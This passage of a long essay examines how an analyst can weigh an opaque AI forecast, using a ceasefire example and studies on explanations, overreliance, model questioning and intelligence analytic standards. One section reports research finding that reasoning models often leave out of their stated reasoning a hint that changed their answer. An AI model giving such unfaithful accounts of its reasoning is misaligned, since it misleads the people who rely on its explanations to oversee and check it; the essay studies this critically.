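Most of the extra damage came where counsellors changed the rating. Without the list, counsellors who changed a high rating were 43 points less likely to be right in ordinary cases, but only 16 points less likely in cases where the list would have included college education. Their instinct about graduates seems to have been less bad than their other instincts. When they saw the list, the 16-point drop grew to about 28 points. Wan and colleagues think the disputed input distracted counsellors from everything else. A counsellor who thinks the model is wrong about degrees may forget that it also used the person's age and length of unemployment.

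The researchers randomised six job centres rather than the 156 counsellors individually, so local differences could explain part of the overall gap, though they less easily explain why it widened when college education appeared. The researchers also examined only one disputed input. Many of the job seekers were looking for work during the pandemic, when a degree may have protected them less than usual. Wan and colleagues accept that in another setting the counsellors' belief might have contained useful information that the model lacked, in which case the conflict would have improved decisions.

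The ceasefire analyst could easily make the counsellors' mistake. She believes the neighbour's election is helping to keep the peace, so if a list showed that the election had raised the machine's forecast by four points, she might reject the whole forecast. Removing those four points would still leave 56%, far above her 20%.

Explanations can also prompt more overrides without making them more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and saw an AI system's guess at whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode the guess 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job, because they suspected gender bias. Their suspicion may have been reasonable, but a guess made for a bad reason can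 still be correct, and these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

In the employment experiment, explanations made counsellors more confident when they listed inputs the counsellors already thought important. The list's effect on confidence was 0.28 points larger, on a five-point scale, when at least four of the six inputs matched the counsellor's view than when none did. The probability counsellors saw already reflected those inputs, so they had little reason to be surer of it.

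Explanations can also change the beliefs people bring to later cases. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had lay people play an investment game and property professionals price German apartments, and showed some participants feature attributions alongside the AI's predictions. The attributions changed participants' mental models, and the changes carried over to related tasks. But participants accepted information that fitted their existing beliefs more readily than information that contradicted them, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate.

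### Mistaking an explanation for advice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. For the ceasefire forecast, it might read, "If aid agencies had stayed, the forecast would have been 35%." That could be true of the model, but a minister would probably take it as a suggestion to bring the agencies back.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether people make this mistake. They asked 93 people in Britain and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom, including his education, his haircuts and whether he rented a penthouse, to predict that he earned less than £30,000. A third also read an explanation for each fact, for example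 that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, whether people with each attribute tend to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to get a pay rise. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not significantly change the first rating (p = 0.36) but clearly raised the second (p < 0.001). Participants became more willing to recommend an office plant, for example, but their recommendations about a further degree or a change of sector hardly changed, probably because they already thought those would help.

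A second experiment, with 271 people, tested a remedy. Half read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations. For those who would also see explanations, the note added that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher pay. Among those who read the note, people who saw explanations were no more willing to recommend changes than people who saw only the prediction. The note appeared on its own page and again before the questions, so a less prominent note might have less effect.

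The effect in the first experiment was small, the system was fictional and the advice had no real consequences for anyone. Still, the warning takes very little effort to add, and the ceasefire analyst could put one at the top of any list of inputs she sends to the minister. She may need it herself, since she is looking for a new cause when a forecast contradicts her account of the war.

### Explained advice, right and wrong

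Most of the machines that now forecast as well as superforecasters are built around language models, which produce written explanations. To test whether these explanations help people tell good advice from bad, researchers need a task with known answers and a machine that is sometimes wrong.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 real cases each. The students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Their pay depended on a scoring rule much like the Brier score. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, and the researchers randomly chose which students would see clinical reasons with it.

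Accuracy was the final probability a student gave to the correct diagnosis. According to the abstract, explanations raised it by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the advice was wrong. The main results table gives 6.3 and 4.9, and the text around it gives a third pair. The direction is the same in all three, but the exact sizes are unreliable.

Khanna and colleagues call this a paradox, which overstates the problem. Explanations help on average when the advice is right more than 52% of the time by the abstract's figures, or 44% by the table's. The advice was right far more often than either threshold, so explanations helped the students overall.

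The cases where the student and the AI disagreed come closer to the analyst's situation.

| First opinions | Final probability on the correct diagnosis, advice only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Student right, AI wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Student wrong, AI right | 74.6% | 88.4% |

The loss in the first row is 14.4 points and the gain in the second is 13.8, so in disagreements like these an explanation helps on average only if the machine is right at least slightly more often than the person. But an analyst who knows that from the two records could give the machine more weight without reading an explanation.

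Explanations raised the students' trust in the AI by about the same amount whether its advice was right or wrong. The researchers used the size of each student's revisions to estimate how accurate the student took the AI to be. When the advice was right, students acted as if the AI were right 84% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. Bad advice that came with an explanation still did about 6.6 points of harm when it was presented as probabilities.

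Innovation screening gives a less favourable result. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and the proposals were real entries to a 2024 health equity competition.

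Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to follow the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. They did better than people working alone, whether they saw only the recommendation or also a written rationale. The rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendations alone, and there were signs that they led screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

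A newer version of the paper reports worse results for the rationales, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). In that version, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, apparently because screeners read the text instead of checking the proposal. The panel is a debatable standard for originality, since experts can also miss good ideas. But both AI groups received the same recommendations, so the difference between them still counts against the rationales.

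A prose rationale would also give the ceasefire analyst a story about hardliners for her memo, so she would no longer have to invent one.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, is one of two other 2026 studies that are weaker evidence than their abstracts suggest. In it, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations. People who found the system transparent trusted it more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning correct answers for wrong advice. With both attitudes controlled for, finding the system transparent was associated with fewer such mistakes.

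But the researchers randomised only who saw explanations, not how transparent each person found the system. Someone who is easily impressed might rate the system as more transparent, trust it more and make more mistakes, without any of these causing another. The correlation between seeing explanations and being misled was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. The experiment gives a plausible account of how explanations could mislead people, but little direct evidence that these ones did.

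Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested text explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgments, well-written text raised confidence but never accuracy. In the first task, readers judged how far off a forecast was likely to be. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the text. Text with no useful content also raised confidence. When the researchers fed the forecasting model corrupted inputs, the explanations seemed to make readers worse at spotting unreliable forecasts.

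However, all these readers were language models used in place of people, so the result is weak evidence of how a human analyst would react. It is more useful as a warning to a ministry that plans to have a second language model check the first one's forecasts.

A bare confidence figure is not clearly better for analysts than reasons. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. However, the differences between the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they dropped "persuasion" from the title and concluded that no single kind of support works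 for every task.

### When explanations help

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows why explanations seldom expose a machine's mistakes. It distinguishes the right answer, the model's answer and the error, meaning whether the two differ. Explanation software works from the model and the case, without using the right answer. A reader can therefore learn from an explanation how the model behaves, but she needs her own knowledge of the subject to tell whether the model is wrong in a particular case. In the paper's experiments, people agreed with the machine more often when the researchers took away the background knowledge that would have let them judge the task.

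Suppose, for example, that the simple model's list ranks the aid agencies' departure first, and the ceasefire analyst knows that they left because a donor cut their budget. Their departure is then not a sign of danger. Without that input, the model would give 40%, so she has a specific reason to discount that part of the forecast.

She should ask for the forecast to be run again without the input instead of subtracting the input's share from the total. Subtracting 17.5 points from 60% gives 42.5%, which is close enough. But in the version with embassy staff as a third input, subtracting the agencies' 8.3 points would give about 52%, while the model would still produce 60% without the agencies because the embassy staffing carries the same signal. She would also have to find out why the embassies cut their staff.

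Combining an explanation with private information in this way is valuable, but people underrate it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants assessed a loan applicant whom an AI had labelled high risk. The applicant had a two-year gap in employment, and participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants would know to distrust the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers led them through this reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

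In another of Chan's experiments, about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk scores, but about 45% chose to see the explanations. People with a financial stake in the loan were especially likely to avoid explanations that might involve race or gender. An analyst may likewise prefer not to read reasons that could cast doubt on her own account.

Explanations also help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes pointed to the wrong exit. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system also drew its route, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, where they could easily have checked the exit themselves, the route made no difference.

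No explanation can do this for the ceasefire forecast, because the analyst cannot trace events through to the end of the 90 days. She can check the facts in an explanation, such as whether a brigade has moved, but she must judge for herself how far they support the 60% forecast.

A forecast can be wrong even when every fact in its explanation is correct. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI, given either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. Explanations helped when they were sound and the advice was right, or when both were flawed. People did worse when the advice was right but the explanation contained many errors, and correct explanations misled them into agreeing with wrong advice. A careful analyst risks this second mistake when she checks every fact in the rationale and takes their accuracy as confirmation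 of the forecast.

A list of the machine's inputs may help an analyst more than an account of its reasoning. In the demand-forecasting experiment, knowing the algorithm's inputs was enough to reduce people's errors.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the forecast

SHAP at least works from the model's actual behaviour. When a language model explains a forecast in prose, it generates more text, which is not guaranteed to describe how it produced the number. The model learned from people's explanations what a good reason for a ceasefire collapsing looks like, so it could write one for a forecast of 60% even if the number came from a betting market or a rough average of past wars.

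Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examined language models choosing between risky options. Asking for a one-sentence explanation as well moved most models' choices closer to those of an ideally rational chooser, but asking for a longer mathematical explanation often reduced that improvement. An analyst who receives a forecast of 60% and then repeats the question with a request for reasons may therefore be reading an explanation of a different forecast.

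Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs that an explanation is faithful.

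Both models are nearly two years old and the rates for current ones may differ. The results also concern hints planted in exam questions, not forecasts about wars. But the omission is the kind that would hurt the analyst most. If the machine had found a market price of 60% and written four paragraphs about military balance, she would count the market's opinion as an independent analysis of the war. (People are no more reliable here, as the analysts studied by Herdağdelen and colleagues showed when they left the agent out of their accounts.)

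The analyst can run a rough version of the same test. Suppose the machine's main stated reason is that hardliners have gained seats on the military council. She asks the question again, adding the assumption that the council has not changed, and repeats both versions several times because the answers vary from run to run. If the average stays near 60% with the added assumption, the hardliners' gains probably had little effect on the forecast. If it falls to 35%, the forecast depends on them, although she still has to find out whether the hardliners did gain seats. She can run this test only with public facts, for the same reason that she could not enter the secret cable.

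The test is harder with a system like Cassi's, in which several models contribute and a last one writes up the result. The write-up may describe one strand of reasoning well and leave out the others. The analyst would need to rerun the whole system, including its searches, with the changed assumption, rather than just ask the last model what it would have said.

### A rule for using explanations

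An explanation may give the analyst something to check, but only what she finds by checking should change her forecast. To separate the effect of those findings from the effect of simply reading the explanation, she can settle on a number before she opens it. In the earlier worked example, that number would be 51%, which she reached by using the two track records to give the machine a weight of 0.77.

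| What she finds | What she changes | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing argument with nothing she can check | Nothing | 51% |
| A real troop movement that she had missed | Her own estimate, from 20% to perhaps 35% | 54% |
| Aid agencies that left because of a budget cut | The machine's figure, from 60% to 40% | 35% |

The troop movement adds only three points because the machine's 60% already includes it. In the last row, she treats the machine as the simple two-input model and corrects its output before combining the forecasts.

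A complete list of sources would also show the analyst whether the machine's inputs included the confidential report on the commanders' trading agreement. She could not tell this from a SHAP display of the top six inputs or a three-paragraph rationale, because both leave out less influential inputs.

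## Revising one's own causal model

The ceasefire analyst now has a forecast she can act on, 51%, but her account of the war still supports about 20%. If the ministry only had to decide whether to move its staff, the forecast would be enough. But the minister will also ask what might save the ceasefire, and the analyst needs a correct account of the war to answer.

Harford argues that the process of making a forecast is often valuable, as well as the resulting number, which is another reason for analysts to keep making their own. He compares taking over a forecast to having a language model write an essay, which skips the thinking that drafting requires. He also cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

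The machine's 60% is by itself enough reason for her to examine her account, but not to rewrite it. In the earlier example with three possible explanations, seeing the forecast raised the chance that she had missed late payments or rising hardliners only from 20% to about a third.

### Responses to a contradiction

*Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) lists seven ways people respond when a finding contradicts a theory they hold. *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) tests that list and adds an eighth response, in which people say they are unsure whether the finding is valid.

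| Response | What the ceasefire analyst might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the finding | Leave the 60% out of her notes and carry on |
| Reject it | Decide that the machine has confused this war with another |
| Profess uncertainty | Say that she can't tell whether the 60% is sound |
| Exclude it | Say that her account covers the two armies, and the machine must be forecasting trouble from local militias |
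| Hold it in abeyance | Admit that her account can't explain 60% yet, but expect that a fuller version will |
| Reinterpret it | Accept the 60% as the risk for ceasefires in general, which leaves room for this one to be safer |
| Make a peripheral change | Keep her account and add that hardliners have been gaining ground |
| Change theory | Conclude that the neighbour's money was keeping the peace and is now running out |

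Only the last two responses change the theory, and only the last replaces it. Keeping the theory can still be right, because the machine may really have confused two wars. A forecast is also weaker evidence than the experimental findings Chinn and Brewer had in mind, since it is a judgment about evidence the analyst hasn't seen.

People's existing commitments strongly affect which response they choose. Chinn and Brewer had 64 undergraduates read seven pieces of evidence for the theory that a meteor caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Half also read about a rival theory that blamed volcanoes. Each student then read a finding that didn't fit the meteor theory, such as evidence that a layer of clay had taken 10,000 years to form, rather than the few months or years the theory implied. Only 4 of the 32 students who firmly believed the meteor theory accepted that the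 finding was both valid and inconsistent with it, compared with 6 of the 10 who preferred the volcano theory.

The researchers had strengthened some of the findings to answer earlier students' objections, but on average readers found these no more believable. Seven of the 16 students who rejected a strengthened finding attacked one of its two lines of evidence and ignored the other. The meteor mattered little to these students, whereas the analyst has relied on her account for five months.

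Reading about the volcano theory didn't make students give up the meteor theory more readily either. Chinn and Brewer were surprised, because scientists often keep a troubled theory until a plausible replacement appears. After the First World War, the geologist Bretz proposed that a single catastrophic flood had carved the deep channels of eastern Washington state. Other geologists resisted the idea until colleagues in Montana found the source of the water, a huge glacial lake that had once emptied westward. Chinn and Brewer suggest that undergraduates feel no pressing need for a theory of extinctions. The analyst does need a theory of the war she studies, so she will probably act more like the geologists and keep her account until she has another.

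According to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, a magazine article on forecasting, many superforecasters with specialist knowledge report that their expertise makes them slower to notice when events have undermined their detailed picture. The article also warns against the opposite mistake of reconsidering everything at each new headline and overcorrecting.

### Acting on a number while its explanation is unknown

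The analyst can decide on the number and the explanation separately, although the two-way dilemma combines them into a single decision. She can act on 51% and record that she doesn't know why the machine gives 60%.

Here she leaves open whether the fault lies in her account, in the machine or in both, whereas if she were holding the forecast in abeyance, she would expect her old account to explain it eventually. She would record the forecast she is using (51%), the forecast her account supports (20%), the explanations she is considering, and the next observation that could tell them apart, such as the neighbour's next payment, due in two weeks.

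The unexplained forecast is good enough for some decisions. The ministry can move staff or book aircraft based on the 51% figure, because those precautions are useful whatever causes a collapse. It shouldn't yet choose between sending monitors and putting pressure on the neighbour, because the better choice depends on the cause.

An analyst who rejects the forecast and keeps her 20% can be just as open. *I defy the data*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that scientists who disbelieve an experimental result should say so openly and make replicating the experiment a priority, instead of looking for discreet ways to discredit it, as they usually do. The analyst can likewise write that she doesn't believe the 60% and name what would change her mind.

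Leaving a question open is uncomfortable, and the note needs a review date because it could become a permanent excuse for not investigating. Tetlock, quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, observes that people often have very limited ability to predict but great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards. Keeping the 31-point gap in her notes at least gives the analyst a record of how much she hasn't explained.

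### Questioning a forecast that cannot be opened

If the machine answers follow-up questions, the analyst can find out where its answers differ from hers without learning how it works. She writes down her own answer to each question first, as she did with the original forecast. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, lists habits that earlier research linked to accurate human forecasting: breaking questions into parts, looking for contradicting evidence and updating in small steps. The analyst can apply these habits to the machine's forecast.

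The analyst starts by removing everything specific to this war and asking the machine about a five-month-old ceasefire in an unnamed country. If it still gave nearly 60%, it would mostly be applying the failure rate of other ceasefires. If it gave 40% instead, something particular to this war would be adding about 20 points.

Next she restores the details and adds one assumption at a time. The numbers here are invented to show the method. Each number from the machine is an average over several runs.

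| Assumption about the next 90 days | Her forecast | Machine's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| One army receives new ammunition | 40% | 62% |
| Trade across the line stops | 35% | 66% |
| The neighbour keeps paying | 15% | 25% |
| The neighbour stops paying | 65% | 75% |

The machine's forecast hardly changes with ammunition, which she had thought important, but changes far more with the payments. She therefore asks how likely the neighbour is to keep paying. Her estimate is 90% and the machine's is 30%.

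She can now split both forecasts into the same parts:

P(collapse) = P(keeps paying) × P(collapse if it keeps paying) + P(stops) × P(collapse if it stops)

- **Analyst:** 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.20
- **Machine:** 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.60

The machine's component forecasts add up to its overall forecast of 60%. This is worth checking, because if they had added up to 45%, they would not have accounted for the overall forecast.

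To find out how much the payments matter, she replaces her own estimate of the chance that the neighbour will keep paying with the machine's 30% and changes nothing else. That gives 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.50. So 30 of the 40 percentage points between the two forecasts come from their different estimates of whether the neighbour will keep paying. The other 10 arise because the machine gives a higher risk of collapse whether or not the payments continue.

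She can investigate this. She makes some calls, learns that the last two payments came late, and lowers her estimate of the chance of continued payment from 90% to 40%. Her forecast becomes 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.45. Her account changes too. She had treated the neighbour's money as secure, and now sees it as the weakest support for the ceasefire.

An analyst with no track records to compare could report the 45%. If she still gives the machine a weight of 0.77, her combined forecast rises to about 57%. That weight is only a rough guide here, because it came from forecasts she had made before questioning the machine. She leaves the 12-point difference marked as unexplained in her notes.

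Changing one assumption at a time can miss causes that work together. New ammunition might matter a great deal to an army once the neighbour stops paying it to stay quiet. Suppose ammunition alone adds 2 points to the machine's forecast, the end of payments alone adds 15, and the two together add 30. The analyst would discover the extra 13 points only by testing both changes together. She can't test every pair, so she should start with the pairs that her own account connects.

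Some vendors supply a daily forecast and answer no questions about it. The analyst can still track when the forecast changes. If it rose from 35% to 60% in one week, she can look for what became public that week, though there are usually several possible causes.

### What the machine's answers leave out

She learned about the late payments from her calls. The machine's answers showed her only what its forecast depends on. A forecast can depend on something that has no effect on the war, as when the simple model's forecast depended on the aid agencies' departure.

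The money itself may keep the peace, because soldiers with wages have no reason to loot. Or it may have no effect and only be a sign of what the neighbour wants. While the neighbour wants quiet, it pays the army and also restrains the commanders, and when it changes its mind, it stops both. In either case, a well-informed machine could give 25% if payments continue and 75% if they stop.

If the wages keep the peace, the ministry could pay them itself and lower the risk from 60% to about 25%. If the payments are only a sign of the neighbour's wishes, paying them would leave the risk at 60%. The minister needs the probability of collapse if somebody makes the payments continue whatever the neighbour wants, which statisticians write as P(collapse | do(payments continue)). They write the probability of collapse when the payments are merely observed to continue as P(collapse | payments continue).

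The analyst can ask the machine what would happen if an outside donor guaranteed the wages, but she has little basis for trusting the answer, because specialists still rate AI systems below top superforecasters on conditional questions. Such forecasts are also hard to score. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026), a paper on forecasting under hypothetical conditions, points out that counterfactual forecasts have no real outcome to compare them with. If the neighbour keeps paying, the analyst can eventually score the machine's 25% but never its 75%.

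Evidence about the cause has to come from the war. If a bank failure once delayed the wages for a month, and the army stayed in its barracks while the neighbour still wanted quiet, then the money probably matters less than the neighbour's wishes.

### Clinicians who question opaque systems

Questioning a machine in this way takes time, and professionals often don't do it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One department used AI to help diagnose lung cancer, another to help diagnose breast cancer, and the third to assess the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

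Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly combined the AI's results with their own judgment. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices, working out how the AI's claims related to what they already knew. This took considerable effort, and they were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments either regularly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

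Two of the three departments therefore behaved much as the two-way dilemma predicts, while the third escaped it. The departments had different tasks and tools, so their attitudes to AI may not explain why they behaved differently. The researchers studied how radiologists worked, so the findings can't show that the questioning made diagnoses more accurate.

*Unlocking the black box* (Hassan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found more willingness to question AI. The study drew on 28 interviews and observations with clinicians in Norway and Egypt, using scenarios in which an AI's prediction contradicted the clinician's judgment. The clinicians questioned the opaque system. When they also received explanations, they questioned it more, trusted it more, were more willing to learn from it and sometimes reconsidered their first judgment. But clinicians discussing a scenario with a researcher have time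 to think, and may question a machine more than they would during a busy shift. The experiments on explanations showed that greater trust isn't evidence of better decisions.

Clinicians may not need to see inside the system to question it. Strümke (2025) describes an 18-month case study of a team developing an AI system to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy. Clinicians trusted the system when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and a simple graph of the prediction was enough to let them do so. The ceasefire analyst makes the same kind of comparison between her conditional forecasts and the machine's.

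### Learning from programs that play Go and chess

The best evidence that an opaque machine can help people improve their own understanding comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. A year later a new version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that, after thousands of years of human study, "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong", which suggests he was ready for what Chinn and Brewer call theory change.

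In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, another superhuman program, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Each move scored 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it lost compared with the program's best move. Scores changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

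The researchers also looked at novel moves, meaning the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. In their regression, novel moves improved by 1.11 points after the programs arrived, and other moves by 0.60. Novel moves had scored 0.61 points worse than other moves, and this gap shrank to 0.09. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game.

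Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves by removing every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had improved too. So had moves later in the game, when players almost always face a position nobody has seen before, and moves just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendation. Memory alone can't explain these improvements, so players had probably learned something more general.

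*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises a natural experiment that makes other changes in professional Go a less likely explanation for players' improvement after the programs appeared. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new software and didn't improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The study also cites Go research in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

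In chess, researchers have tried to extract what a program knows and teach it to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They compared its internal activity along the line of play it chose, z⁺, with its activity along a worse line, z⁻. They then looked for the simplest list of numbers v that separated the two:

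minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at each step t

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. The researchers treated each v as a candidate concept and kept it only if it passed two tests. Example positions had to help a weaker version of AlphaZero solve new positions of the same kind, and the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test alone removed 97.6% of the candidates.

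Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation, and tried new puzzles. The four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

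The study had no comparison group, and the lesson may partly have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also needed access to AlphaZero's internal activity, which the ceasefire analyst doesn't have for her machine.

Go players have other advantages that the analyst lacks. They can ask a program to evaluate any position, try a different move and see at once how the winning chances change. This is the questioning procedure from the ceasefire example, but Go players can repeat it thousands of times under fixed rules with the whole board in view. The analyst waits 90 days for one outcome, and by the next ceasefire the armies, the funders and the machine may all have changed.

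A Go player who disagrees with the machine can also assume that the mistake is their own. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. The best forecasting machines have only matched superforecasters, so the mistake about the ceasefire could easily be the machine's.

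The analyst can still get faster feedback by forecasting events that are relevant to both her account and the machine's answers. For example, she will know in two weeks whether the next payment arrived on time. Twenty such forecasts a year would show her which parts of her account are unreliable well before she had seen twenty ceasefires end.

### When causal information makes decisions worse

Experts may do worse if a vendor tries to save them this work by supplying a ready-made diagram of what causes ceasefires to fail. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 Americans how a student could avoid gaining weight in her first year at college. The choices were a half-hour walk each weekend, a healthy diet, less television and avoiding her friends. Participants who also saw a correct text or diagram about the causes of weight gain chose the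 healthy diet, which the researchers counted as the right answer, less often than those who saw neither.

A second experiment, on managing diabetes, helped to explain why. Causal information improved the decisions and raised the confidence of people with no personal experience of the disease, but had the opposite effects on people with such experience. A further experiment suggested that the harm may come more from feeling familiar with a subject than from knowing about it. These were quick decisions about daily life, but the ceasefire analyst would share the problem Zheng and colleagues identify of combining a new causal model with existing beliefs. She would probably do better to test her own account one link at a time, as she did with the payments, than to work from somebody else's diagram.

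The analyst may learn about the machine as well as the war. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, propose that people who work with AI need three mental models: one of the subject, one of how the AI processes information, and one of where their abilities and the AI's complement each other. They suggest that people develop the first by seeing data in context, the second through clearer information about the AI's reasoning, and the third through feedback on performance. Nobody has yet tested the whole framework, but it fits the ceasefire example. The late payments changed the analyst's model of the war. The fact that ammunition doesn't affect the machine's forecast belongs in her model of the machine until she has evidence that ammunition really doesn't matter.

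Holstein and Satzger also warn against letting a person's mental models converge with the AI's. If the analyst gradually revised her view of every war to match the machine's forecasts, her errors would become more like its errors, and her own forecast would add less to the machine's. She should therefore change her account only where she has found evidence about the war, such as the late payments, even if the rest of it conflicts with the machine's forecast.

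## Reporting a judgment that rests on an opaque forecast

The ceasefire analyst's own account of the war, corrected for the late payments, supports 45%. Combining that with the machine's 60% gives 57%, which she now has to defend to a minister who may evacuate an embassy because of it. Her best reason for the extra 12 points is that the machine has a better record than she does. But reviewers expect an assessment to contain reasons about the war, and they would probably accept a story about hardliners more readily.

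The minister has a right to know where the 12 points came from. A counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate, having others observe and make sense of the world for them because those people can do it (Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, September 2026). An analyst who takes much of her forecast from a machine has in turn delegated part of that work to the machine.

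### What American standards require

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, Congress ordered the American intelligence agencies to adopt common standards of analysis (Belfer Center, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current version is *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015, with later amendments). Several of its requirements are hard to meet when a judgment rests on an opaque forecast.

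| What an analyst must do | The difficulty with the machine's 60% |
|---|---|
| Identify sources and methods, and describe their quality | She can name the system and give its record, but not the evidence behind this forecast |
| State how likely an event is, and how confident she is in the basis for that | Confidence normally rests on evidence and logic, and she can see neither |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | The 60% is a judgment, but not hers |
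| Support each judgment with information and coherent reasoning | Her reasoning supports only 45% |
| Explain any change from earlier assessments | She knows that the machine's forecast moved her, but not what produced it |

Yet the same directive requires analysts to make the most accurate judgments they can and to use all relevant information available. If 57% is a better forecast than 45%, she would breach those standards by leaving out the machine's forecast. The directive doesn't rank its standards, so it doesn't directly settle what she should do.

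It does contain two rules that she could borrow. When two agencies disagree significantly, analysts must tell the reader, and she could report the machine's forecast in the same way, as a differing forecast from a source with a good record. Analysts must also state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is false. She assumes that the system will be about as accurate on this ceasefire as it was on past questions. If that is false, her forecast returns to 45%.

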